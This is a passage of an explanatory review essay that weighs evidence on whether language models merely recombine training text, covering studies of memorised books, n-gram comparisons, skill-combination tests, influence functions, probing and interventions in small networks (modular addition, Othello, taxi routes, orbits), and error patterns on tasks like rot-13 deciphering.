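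The human text came from 1,210 Reddit and scientific documents outside the training data. When the models continued a 1,000-token extract from one of these documents, SmolLM scored about 1 and SmolLM2 slightly more. When they wrote without context, their output was closer to the training text, though the similarity mostly fell as the pieces got longer. Davydov and colleagues conclude that the models generalise to some extent but draw on much longer stretches of training text than Merrill and colleagues had reported.

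These scores are medians, so they would hardly change if a model copied a few passages word for word. A high score is also hard to interpret, since an output may resemble a training document only because many people have written about the same subject.

### Books that a model can recite

Some models have memorised whole books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers are known to have used for training. It covered only base models, which continue text and have not been tuned to chat.

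Cooper and colleagues gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They repeated this every ten characters through the book. Because the token probabilities multiply, even a model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.9 would reproduce the passage only 0.5 per cent of the time. They count a passage as memorised if its probability is at least 0.1 per cent, which requires an average of about 0.87 per token.

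To check that models don't reach this threshold by luck, the researchers tested Llama models on books published after the models were trained. In one, a 2025 novel, the only passages above the threshold were the copyright notice and popular quotations. Every other passage was at least a trillion times less probable than the threshold.

The next table gives the share of two books that lies within passages with a probability of at least 1 per cent.

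| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

All three models were trained on Books3. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter* so thoroughly that Cooper and colleagues could generate nearly the whole book from its opening characters, "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search, a method without randomness that keeps several probable continuations and chooses the most probable at the end. Apart from the opening, they supplied only the chapter headings. The generated text had a similarity of 0.992 to the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

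But the same model had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of randomly chosen passages from Books3, and most of the 200 books were hardly memorised at all. The models memorised popular books and famous quotations much more than obscure ones, probably because the popular ones appear in many places on the web. For example, the seven largest models had all memorised the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which contain quotations that many websites repeat.

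So the copying claim is true of particular passages in particular models. The experiment doesn't measure how often models copy in ordinary use, since few users begin by typing 50 tokens from a novel. It probably also underestimates how much the models have memorised, because the threshold is strict and prompting with longer extracts produced more memorised text.

### How well counts reproduce a model's predictions

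The best evidence for the joining claim comes from comparing a model's predictions with predictions based on counts of word sequences in its training text. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) trained a 160-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and a larger transformer on Wikipedia. Nguyen also counted the word sequences in both training texts and used simple rules to turn the counts into predictions.

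Nguyen compared a transformer's predictions with those of 378 rules based on counts from the training text. Each rule uses up to the last seven tokens, and can keep each one, drop it or replace it with a wildcard. After "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed "the tired dog" in the training text. Another drops "tired" and counts what followed "the dog". A third replaces "tired" with a wildcard and counts what followed "the", any one word, and "dog". For each context in a set of new texts, Nguyen found the rule whose next-token distribution was closest to the transformer's, and checked whether both had the same most probable token.

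| Method of choosing a rule | Same top token, TinyStories | Same top token, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the longest run, up to seven tokens, that occurs in the training text | 57% | 44% |
| Choose the closest rule, with runs of any length up to seven | 65% | 53% |
| The same, but rules can also drop tokens | 71% | 59% |
| The same, but rules can also use wildcards | 79% | 68% |

These figures are high for such simple rules. The first row is an ordinary n-gram model, and its predictions match the transformer's on more than half of the tokens in children's stories.

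In the other three rows, however, the program uses the transformer's answer to choose a rule. Nguyen points out that with enough rules, one will always match. A set with one rule for each word in the vocabulary, each always predicting its own word, would match the transformer's top token every time. He therefore also measured how much probability would have to move between tokens to make a rule's distribution identical to the transformer's. For the closest of all 378 rules, it was 27 per cent on TinyStories and 39 per cent on Wikipedia. For the ordinary n-gram model, it was 47 and 60 per cent.

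The rules also leave out how the transformer chooses between them. It may act as if it is using "the dog" in one story and "the tired dog" in another, and the reason could lie anywhere in the context. Nguyen therefore says the rules describe the predictions but don't explain them. To use them as evidence that the model only joins sequences, someone would need a simple way to predict which rule fits before seeing the model's prediction. Nguyen thinks the best current models clearly go well beyond such rules, and suggests that rules about categories of words might describe them better. Such rules, like Pereira's word classes, would support the claim about surface patterns rather than the claim about joining sequences.

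Liu and colleagues removed the limit on sequence length. To predict the next token, their model finds the longest run of tokens immediately before it that also occurs in the corpus, and uses what followed that run there. On new human text, the model gave the correct token a probability above one half in 47 per cent of cases, compared with 29 per cent for a model limited to five-token sequences. It was good at completing long words, common phrases and names, such as "Trinity College" after "educated at Tr". When the matching run had at least 15 tokens, it was right more than 75 per cent of the time.

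Counts from a corpus of 360 billion tokens predicted nearly half of that text, though the people who wrote it hadn't consulted the corpus. High agreement with such counts is therefore weak evidence that a writer, human or machine, produced a text from them. The same caution applies to Nguyen's 79 per cent.

Cases where a model and the counts disagree tell us more. When Meta's Llama 2 gave the correct next token a very low probability, Liu and colleagues' count-based model was still right more than 20 per cent of the time. A network that simply looked up the longest match would have got those tokens right too. (Llama 2's training text isn't public, so some of the matching passages may not have been in it.)

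Transformers are also rather poor at imitating tables of counts. Svete and Cotterell proved that a transformer can represent any n-gram model, but training won't necessarily produce one. According to *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024), transformers learn n-gram models with arbitrary probabilities less well than simple counting methods do. Arbitrary probabilities follow no pattern, so a learner has to estimate each one separately.

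### Why the output has to be correct as well as new

A model that writes a new sequence hasn't copied the whole sequence, but it may still have joined pieces of its training text. N-gram models write new sequences this way, such as the bigram model's "Sam I do not like green eggs and ham". A program that picked words from a dictionary at random would score even higher on a test of novelty, since almost none of its five-word runs would occur anywhere else.

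In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions in short pieces of fiction. Half of the passages in the main study came from the *New Yorker* and half from OLMo and OLMo-2, two models with public training text. The writers rated whether each expression made sense, fitted its context and was original, and an expression counted as creative if it did all three. The quarter of expressions that were newest by n-gram counts failed this test in about 91 per cent of ratings. Some creative expressions, such as one human author's "Even when you're here, you're not here", used very familiar word sequences.

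In the models' writing, more novel expressions were less likely to fit their context. For OLMo-2, the odds that an expression fitted fell by about 38 per cent with each standard deviation increase in novelty. Saakyan and colleagues found no such effect in the human writing. This gives some support to critics who call the models' output haphazard, but only 8 per cent of ratings across all the passages marked an expression as a poor fit.

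An output counts against the joining claim only if it is new and also correct in a way that joining sequences by their counts wouldn't reliably achieve. The original GPT-3's additions met this standard fairly well, since hardly any of the sums occurred in its training text. Davydov and colleagues made a similar check on SmolLM. They measured novelty only for correct answers to mathematics problems and factual questions, and for rewritten texts that were close enough to a reference version. Novelty varied with the type of task and was higher after instruction tuning.

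### Asking for combinations that the training text can't contain

Researchers who cannot see the training text can instead test a model on combinations of skills, because there are too many combinations for any training text to contain most of them. Arora and Goyal (2023) argue this by counting in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*. If language use involves 10,000 basic skills, such as using a metaphor or working out whom "they" refers to, there are about 4 × 10^14 possible sets of four. Even if each of the 15 trillion tokens in a large training text began a passage with a different set of four skills, the text would cover less than 4 per cent of the sets. A model that could handle 10 per cent of them must therefore handle some that it has never seen.

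Arora and Goyal give a theory of why a model might be able to handle that many. It starts from the observation that loss falls predictably as models and training texts grow. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because writers often have several good ways to continue. The rest roughly halves when both the model and its training text become ten times larger. Arora and Goyal assume that this avoidable part reflects failures to understand pieces of text, and that each piece requires a random set of skills. Under these assumptions, as the model makes fewer mistakes, it improves on sets of skills almost as fast as on single skills.

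The theory depends heavily on the assumption that skills occur in random sets. Real writers favour some combinations, so a model could lower its average loss by getting better at the common ones while remaining poor at the rest. The theory also does not define a skill. Researchers therefore need to test real models on specific combinations of skills.

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) describes such a test, built from 101 language skills and 100 uncommon topics. A program picks several skills and a topic at random, and a chatbot has to write a short text on that topic that uses all the skills. The text must have fewer sentences than there are skills, so the chatbot can't write one sentence for each skill.

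In one example, the topic was duelling and the skills were metaphor, self-serving bias, statistical syllogism (reasoning from what is true of most members of a group) and everyday physics. GPT-4 wrote a boast in which a duellist says his victory in a "dance with steel" is as certain as a falling object hitting the ground. He reasons that he is nimble because most renowned duellists are, and says he could lose only if the ground were uneven. The answer was one sentence too long, and GPT-4 corrected this when asked to check it.

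Yu and colleagues gave each chatbot three attempts at every combination and counted the best one. The table shows how often Llama 2 70B Chat and GPT-4, the strongest of the ten models they tested, got full marks.

| Number of skills | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-4, strict version | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 28% | 2% | 0% | not tested | not tested |

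The strict version leaves out combinations with any of the 17 most common skills, and gives no credit for a skill if the text mentions it by name. Yu and colleagues used it to estimate how many of GPT-4's successes were new. The expected number of times that a particular combination of *k* skills and a topic occurs in the training text is

(frequency of a skill)^k × (frequency of a topic) × (number of sentences)

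They put these values at no more than 0.0144, 0.0022 and 50 billion. For five skills, the expected number is then about 0.07, so at most 7 per cent of the combinations should occur in the text. GPT-4 succeeded on 12 per cent, so even if it succeeded on every combination it had seen, more than a third of its successes must have been on new ones. For six skills, the expected number is only 0.001 and GPT-4 succeeded on 8 per cent, so nearly all of those successes should have been on new combinations.

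The calculation multiplies the skills' frequencies, which assumes that skills occur independently. Yu and colleagues checked this assumption only for pairs. If sets of five occur together 1.8 times as often as the calculation predicts, the combinations in the training text could account for all of GPT-4's successes. The result for six skills is much more secure, because the estimate would have to be about 80 times too low for the same to be true. It would also hold if GPT-4's training text, which isn't public, was much larger than the one Yu and colleagues used for their estimates. But only about a third of randomly chosen sets of six avoid all the common skills, so if the strict version reused the original 100 combinations, its 8 per cent success rate represents only about three successes.

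There is also some doubt about the grading, because GPT-4 graded its own answers and Yu and colleagues noticed that models tended to favour their own family. They checked samples by hand and found GPT-4 a reasonable grader, though human graders often disagreed with each other. All the models had also been through post-training, so we can't tell from the results what next-token training achieves by itself. Skill-Mix is good evidence that chatbots can do more than reproduce combinations they have seen, but GPT-4 may still have learned general patterns for metaphors and syllogisms that it can fit to any topic.

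### Tracing answers to training documents

Researchers can also try to identify which training documents made a particular answer more likely. In principle, they could remove one document, retrain the model and see how the answer's probability changes. Doing this for millions of documents would take far too much computation, so they estimate the effect with influence functions. Roughly, they calculate how training on a document would shift the model's weights, and whether that shift would raise or lower the answer's probability.

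In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million pre-training documents by their influence on the models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. A factual question might ask for the height of the tallest mountain, and a mathematical one for the value of (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line between two points.

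If the models retrieve stored answers, the most influential documents should contain those answers. Ruis and colleagues looked for the answers in the top 500 documents for each question.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For the mathematical questions, the influential documents often showed how to solve that kind of problem. For instance, JavaScript code that calculates a slope ranked highly for slope questions. For the larger model, documents explaining the method appeared in the top 100 for all 20 slope questions. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence answers to others with different numbers, whereas different factual questions mostly depended on different documents.

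Ruis and colleagues examined only 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of the pre-training text. The main objection, which they raise themselves, is that the most influential documents may have been rare ones outside the sample that could have contained the answers. They think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They also point out that the sample contained answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, in documents that didn't rank in the top 500. However, they found a complete answer for only one of the 20, and very few steps for the slope questions. The absence of answers from the top 500 is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears. The correlation between questions of the same type is more convincing, because it mostly disappeared in a control experiment with questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning.

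Ruis and colleagues expected influence to be more concentrated for factual questions if reasoning draws on many documents and facts on a few, but in the larger model it was more concentrated for mathematical questions. Their method ignores the attention layers, and it measures the influence of pre-training even though the models that produced the answers had also had instruction tuning. They tested only problems that the models usually got right, and they don't claim that models never retrieve an answer or that the models' reasoning is robust.

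The models may have learned a template for slope problems and filled in the numbers, but a template for (7 − 4) × 7 doesn't contain the 3 or the 21. The model must also have either stored the results of such small calculations or have some way of working them out. Influence scores can't distinguish between these possibilities, because they measure which documents affected the weights, not what the weights compute.

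## Looking inside the model for what computes the prediction

To find out what a network's weights compute, researchers examine its activations, usually in four steps:

1. Name a fact that the network would need if it worked in a certain way. For example, a network that adds 58 and 47 has to arrive at 105.
2. Train a probe to read that fact off the activations.
3. As a control, train the same kind of probe on a network with the same design but random weights.
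4. Intervene by changing the activations so that the probe reads a different fact, and check whether the output changes to match.

An accurate probe shows that a fact can be recovered from a network's activations, but the network may not have computed that fact, because the probe can do part of the computation. Suppose a network stores 58 as one activation and 47 as another, and never adds them. Even a linear probe, which only multiplies activations by fixed weights and adds the results, could give both a weight of 1 and output 105.

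The control tests a probe on a network with random weights. This network has learned nothing, but its activations still carry information about the input. If the probe does as well there as on the trained network, its success is not evidence of what the trained network learned. If it does much better on the trained network, training has at least made the fact easier to read from the activations.

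The network may still not use the fact. If researchers change the activations so that the probe reads 106 but the model keeps answering 105, the probe has probably found a by-product. If the answer changes to 106, the fact affects the output in the cases they tested, though the network may have other ways to reach the same answer.

These experiments are most informative about next-token training when the network has had no other training. Many researchers therefore train small networks on games or sums, where they can also calculate exactly what the network should track.

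### Addition by trigonometry

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out nearly everything one small transformer does. They trained it on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again from 0, so 100 + 20 gives 120 − 113 = 7.

The network reads two numbers and an equals sign, and predicts the answer as the next token. Each of the 113 numbers is a separate token, and nothing in the input indicates that 21 comes after 20. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

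The method it learned is easiest to picture as a clock with 113 hours. Turning the hand by 100 hours and then by another 20 takes it past the top and on to 7. Millière and Buckner describe this as representing numbers as rotations and composing them. The network doesn't store the angle of the hand. It stores the angle's cosine and sine, which vary in waves as the number rises, and it combines two numbers *a* and *b* with these identities from school trigonometry:

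cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Here *w* is the angle between one hour and the next, which is 360/113 degrees on the simplest clock. For 100, the cosine is 0.7499 and the sine is −0.6615. For 20, they are 0.4428 and 0.8966. The first identity gives 0.3321 + 0.5931, or 0.9252, which is the cosine for 7. The network doesn't need to subtract 113, because a full turn brings the hand back to the same place.

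The network then scores every possible answer *c* by computing cos(w(a+b−c)), which it can get from the two results above and the cosine and sine of *wc*. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for any other. But on a single clock, the highest-scoring wrong answer is only slightly lower, at 0.998. The network therefore uses five clocks, whose hands move 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 hours for each step from one number to the next. The table shows the scores of three possible answers to 100 + 20 if all the clocks count equally.

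| Answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 15 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The answers 15 and 7 have nearly the same cosine on the clocks that move 14 and 42 hours at a time, but their cosines differ more on the other three. Since 113 is prime, no wrong answer has a cosine of exactly 1 on any of these clocks, so the right answer always has the highest total. A softmax turns the totals into probabilities. The trained network's scores are much further apart than those in the table. Its average loss on new pairs was about 0.00000024 nats, which corresponds to a probability of more than 0.9999997 for the right answer.

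This network outputs a list of probabilities, and a program could sample from it at any temperature. Its method is trigonometry all the same.

The evidence for this is stronger than a probe alone could give. A formula that adds up the five cosines accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five waves from the scores, the loss rose. When they kept the five and removed everything else, the loss fell by 70 per cent, so the rest had been making the predictions slightly worse. Deleting the part of the activations that carries the five cosines and sines raised the loss to 5.27 nats, worse than the 4.73 nats for guessing evenly among 113 answers.

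The network first memorised the training pairs and did badly on all the others. Over the next 8,000 or so passes through the training pairs, it gradually developed the trigonometric method, although its loss hardly changed on either the training pairs or new ones. Then the memorised answers faded, and after about 10,000 passes its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late jump grokking. The network got every training pair right both before and after the jump, at first by recalling stored answers and later by using a method that works on any pair.

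The change depended on weight decay as well as the prediction loss. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step of training, which favours methods that work with small weights. Without it or something similar, the networks never got beyond memorising. With enough training pairs, however, the loss on old and new pairs fell together, without a delay.

*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) mentions earlier work in which networks without attention solved modular addition without these trigonometric identities, so the training objective alone doesn't determine which method a network learns. The method also isn't specific to token prediction. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports it in a network that generates images and doesn't predict tokens.

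These networks were trained only on one kind of sum, repeated thousands of times. They show that next-token training can produce a method of calculation, but a language model is trained on text in which sums are scattered among recipes, novels and other writing.

### Two accounts of arithmetic in language models

Two groups have studied how pre-trained language models do ordinary addition, and their descriptions seem to conflict. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark argue that three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters do something similar to the small network. They found that the models represent a number as a point on a helix, or coil. More exactly, the representation combines a straight line, which gives the number's size, with clocks that have 2, 5, 10 and 100 hours.

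For 58 + 47, the ten-hour clock starts at 8, moves forward 7 hours and stops at 5, the last digit of the answer. The hundred-hour clock also stops at 5, so the answer ends in 05. The straight line separates 105 from 5 and 205. Kantamneni and Tegmark supported this account with interventions as well as probes.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They examined individual neurons, the units that each compute one activation. They found many that respond to a simple pattern in the numbers, such as one number falling within a certain range, and raise the scores of certain answers. They call these partial rules a "bag of heuristics" and found that together they explain most of the models' right answers.

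Suppose one such rule favours answers from 100 to 109 and another favours answers ending in 5. Neither rule can add 58 and 47, but 105 is the only answer both favour. With enough such rules, a model could get most sums right without a general method for addition.

Both studies examined the base models GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, so a difference between models can't explain the disagreement. The two accounts may partly describe the same thing at different scales. Either a clock with ten hours or a group of neurons that respond to different final digits could supply the last digit of the answer, and rules about ranges do roughly the same job as the straight line. The disagreement is about whether the parts form one method that works for every pair of numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark worked with numbers below 100, where a good collection of partial rules would give nearly the same answers as a general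 method.

Both accounts count against the claim that the model only recombines words. A rule that favours answers ending in 5 isn't a sequence from the training text, and it also applies to sums that nobody has written down. It differs from a template with blanks too, because no single rule determines the answer. But having a collection of such rules isn't the same as knowing how to add, because the rules may fail on sums that a general method would get right.

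### Finding a board and changing it

One long-running dispute about what next-token training produces concerns the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs, black on one side and white on the other, on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then flip over. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs all over the board, and those colours keep changing.

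Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5 or D6. The model wasn't given the rules or a picture of the board, and nothing in its input showed that C4 and C5 are neighbours. In new games, its most probable next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. To check whether the model had memorised games, the researchers trained another without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That model's error rate was 0.02 per cent.

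Legal moves are weak evidence that a model represents the board, though. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that has no information about the grid and always gives each column a probability of one seventh will make a legal move in over 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

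Li and colleagues trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong at every layer, hardly better than the figure of about 27 per cent on a network with random weights. A slightly more complex probe, a small neural network, got only 1.7 per cent wrong at the best layer. The same probe got about 25 per cent wrong on the random network, so it couldn't have been working out the board by itself.

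*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the model records whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, so a black disc counts as "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. The earlier linear probe did poorly because it was trained to tell black discs from white ones. Linear probes trained on "mine" and "yours" read 99.6 per cent of squares correctly at the best layer, so the board is stored in a simpler form than the poor result had suggested. Because a linear probe can compute so little by itself, this is better evidence than the original result that the model represents the board. It also shows why a failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing.

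The interventions matter more for the recombination claim. Li and colleagues altered the activations so that the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers would otherwise restore information about the original board. If the altered board had N legal moves, they took the model's N most probable moves and counted the mismatches between the two sets. They found 0.12 mismatches on average, compared with 2.68 without the edits.

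In half of the tests, the altered board was one that no legal game can reach. The model's moves fitted these boards even better, with 0.06 mismatches instead of 2.59. It produced the moves that the rules require, which a model that only continued familiar sequences could not do, because no game in the training text leads to such a board.

Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a much simpler edit. They added a fixed set of numbers to the activations to change a disc from "yours" to "mine", which left an average of 0.10 mismatches. They also used this method to erase a disc, which left an average of 0.02 mismatches.

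The model seems to combine its record of the board with shortcuts that work later in the game. In the second half of a game, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board does, so the model can't be deriving those moves from a finished board. As the board fills up, fewer squares are empty and each is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough. But the model still seems to use its record of the board late in the game, because editing that record changed late moves as expected, with 0.11 mismatches.

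### How complete the board is

A model with a perfect record of the board would treat two games alike whenever they lead to the same position, regardless of move order. Vafa and colleagues tested this in 2024 using only the model's output. They took pairs of openings that lead to the same board and checked whether the model allowed the same continuations after both. They also took pairs that lead to different boards and checked whether it could identify continuations that are legal on one board but not the other. Finally, they had the model play whole games and replaced some of its moves with other legal ones.

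They tested two models from Li and colleagues' study. One was trained on the random games and the other on about 112,000 games people played at Othello championships.

| Test | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| Same board: allowed the same continuations | 0% | 98% |
| Different boards: identified continuations legal on only one | 27% | 100% |
| Played a whole legal game with 10% of its moves replaced | 5% | 97% |

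Only the model trained on championship games had a fragile Othello board, although people often cite this work as evidence that the board is fragile in general. The model trained on random games, which gave the clearest results in the probing experiments, passed nearly perfectly. The championship model failed even though a probe could read over 90 per cent of its squares correctly, so someone who relied on the probe alone would have missed the problem.

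Vafa and colleagues found the same thing with directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. They trained a transformer on the shortest routes between pairs of junctions, written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "east". It found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs, and a probe could read its current location 91 per cent of the time. Yet it passed the same-position test in only 10 per cent of cases. When the researchers replaced 1 per cent of its turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability, the share of routes it completed fell from 99 to 66 per cent. When they replaced 10 per cent, it fell to 6 per cent. They also drew the street map that best fitted a model's directions, and it contained streets that couldn't physically exist.

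A model trained on random routes performed much better on detours, though the map that fitted its directions was still incoherent. In both Othello and Manhattan, training on random data produced a more complete record than training on data from people or programs pursuing a goal. The random data covered many more positions, but there was also far more of it, so these experiments don't show which difference mattered.

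In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) later examined how a trained model learns something new. They randomly assigned each Othello board a label of 0 or 1 and trained the model further on 100 labelled examples. A model that organises games by their boards should give the same label to any two games that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had learned to predict moves scored 0.70, and one without that training scored 0.71. So learning to predict moves hadn't made the model more likely to give the same label to games with identical boards.

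The model was more likely to confuse two different boards if they had the same legal next moves. A model trained to write out the whole board often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. The models seemed to keep enough of the board to predict the next move and to represent the rest less accurately.

The same paper also contains evidence in the models' favour. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to identify which colour had more discs on the board. The one that had already learned to predict moves was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the one trained from scratch. Predicting moves had therefore taught the model something about the board that was useful for another task.

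Rofin and colleagues suggest why the network tracks some squares less accurately. At any point in a game, some discs have no effect on which moves are legal next. Keeping track of them doesn't reduce the loss on the next move, so the network can learn about them only through pre-caching and circuit sharing.

To test this, Rofin and colleagues trained their own Othello model and compared squares that affected the next move with squares that didn't. Probes read the relevant squares better at every layer, and the gap widened in deeper layers. The researchers then estimated how much each source of training had contributed. The loss on the next move clearly helped the model represent the relevant squares but had no measurable effect on the irrelevant ones, which explains why the model tracks those less well. It still tracks them because later moves and shared weights helped it represent them.

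Much of the remaining disagreement is about what should count as a world model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) defines it as a representation or mapping of a world, ideally one that preserves the world's structure. Li and colleagues showed that the model has such a representation and uses it. Vafa and colleagues also require the model to treat identical positions identically, even in tasks it has never done. The two sets of results are compatible, because a model can use a record of the board without organising everything it learns around it.

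### Predicting planets without gravity

The most striking result for critics comes from physics. Vafa, Chang and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of the planets. Its predictions were almost perfect, and remained accurate a hundred steps ahead. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force of gravity on a planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to

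m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and *r* is the distance between them. They used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, and applied it to the transformer's predictions. It found a different formula for each sample of solar systems, and none made physical sense. According to one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When Vafa and colleagues gave a simple method the true masses, positions and speeds, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

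This refutes the idea that a model that predicts something almost perfectly must have found the law behind it. But the model could predict the positions of planets in solar systems that weren't in its training data, so the result doesn't show that it joins pieces of old orbits. Johannes Kepler also predicted planetary positions very accurately from the shapes of orbits, decades before Newton explained those orbits with a force. The transformer may have learned something comparable. The experiment measures how the model handles a new task with a few examples, and is weaker evidence of how it calculates positions.

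### Information about later text

Researchers can look up the state of a game or a solar system, but most text has no state they can look up. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used a more general idea, the belief state, in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream*. If some hidden process produces the text, a belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would give to the possible states of that process after reading the text so far.

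A belief state can contain more than the next-token distribution. For example, if a source endlessly repeats A B A C, the next token is certain to be A after either B or C. The next-token distributions are identical, but the belief states differ because the token after that A will be C in the first case and B in the second.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on the output of artificial random processes, for which they could calculate every belief state. Linear probes could read the belief states from the activations, even for a process whose belief states form a fractal. The activations also differed between belief states with the same next-token distribution. Probes show what information the networks hold more clearly than how they use it, but the results agree with Rofin and colleagues' finding that networks learn more than they need to predict the next token.

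*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports signs of similar planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it wrote any of the second line, its activations represented "rabbit" as a possible last word. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". This is stronger evidence of planning than a probe's success at predicting later words, because Rofin and colleagues found that probes can succeed without any planning by the model.

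*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is the study of line breaks that Scott Alexander cites. In text with lines of a fixed width, the same model counts the characters on the current line so far and compares the count with the width to determine whether the next word will fit. It has to compute the count because its input consists of tokens of different lengths.

Claude 3.5 Haiku has had post-training, so neither study shows what pre-training does by itself. Both skills would help a model predict ordinary web text, which includes plenty of poems and text with fixed line widths, but researchers would have to repeat the experiments on a base model to find out whether pre-training alone can produce these skills.

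### Which versions of the claim survive

The claim that next-token training can teach a network only to join sequences applies to every such network, so one clear counterexample refutes it. The network that adds with trigonometry is a counterexample, and so is the Othello model that found the right moves on impossible boards. Critics can still make the weaker claim that large language models in particular only join sequences. The studies of arithmetic count against that claim for sums but don't rule it out for other subjects, and a model that has memorised most of *Harry Potter* is still copying when it recites the book.

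The claim about surface patterns holds up better. A probe could read the location from the taxi model, but the model's map was impossible, and the orbit model predicted planets' motion without using the law of gravity. A critic can reasonably say that these models learned only regularities that were good enough for the prediction. The claim fits the Othello model trained on random games much less well, because when researchers found and changed its record of the board, the model produced moves that followed the rules for the changed board.

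A partial rule, such as one that favours sums ending in 5, is more than a habit of putting certain words together because it depends on a real property of numbers, but it covers only part of addition. A critic may still call it a surface pattern because the last digits are visible in the text. The critic then also has to accept that surface patterns can produce correct answers to questions nobody has asked before, which the claim that a model "only" recombines words was supposed to rule out.

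## Testing whether errors follow the probability of words

A program that adds numbers is as accurate when the answer is 1,037 as when it is 1,000, although people write 1,000 much more often. If a language model chose words by how common they are, it would make more mistakes when the right answer is rare. Researchers can test this by comparing accuracy on the same task while varying only how common the correct answer is in written text. The task needs one right answer that people can work out without knowing how common it is.

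### Probable and improbable answers to a cipher

The best-known test uses a cipher called rot-13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet and starts again at A after Z. "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". People use it online to hide spoilers. Deciphering a message means moving every letter back 13 places, whatever its content.

The test first appeared in a preprint, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). In the journal version, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, tested five models on messages of three kinds, with 100 of each:

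- Probable sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?"
- Grammatical sentences with some unlikely words swapped in, such as "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"
- The same unlikely words shuffled, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

GPT-4 deciphered 51 per cent of the probable sentences and 13 per cent of the shuffled ones. It showed similar gaps on other tasks with a single right answer.

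| Task | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decipher rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

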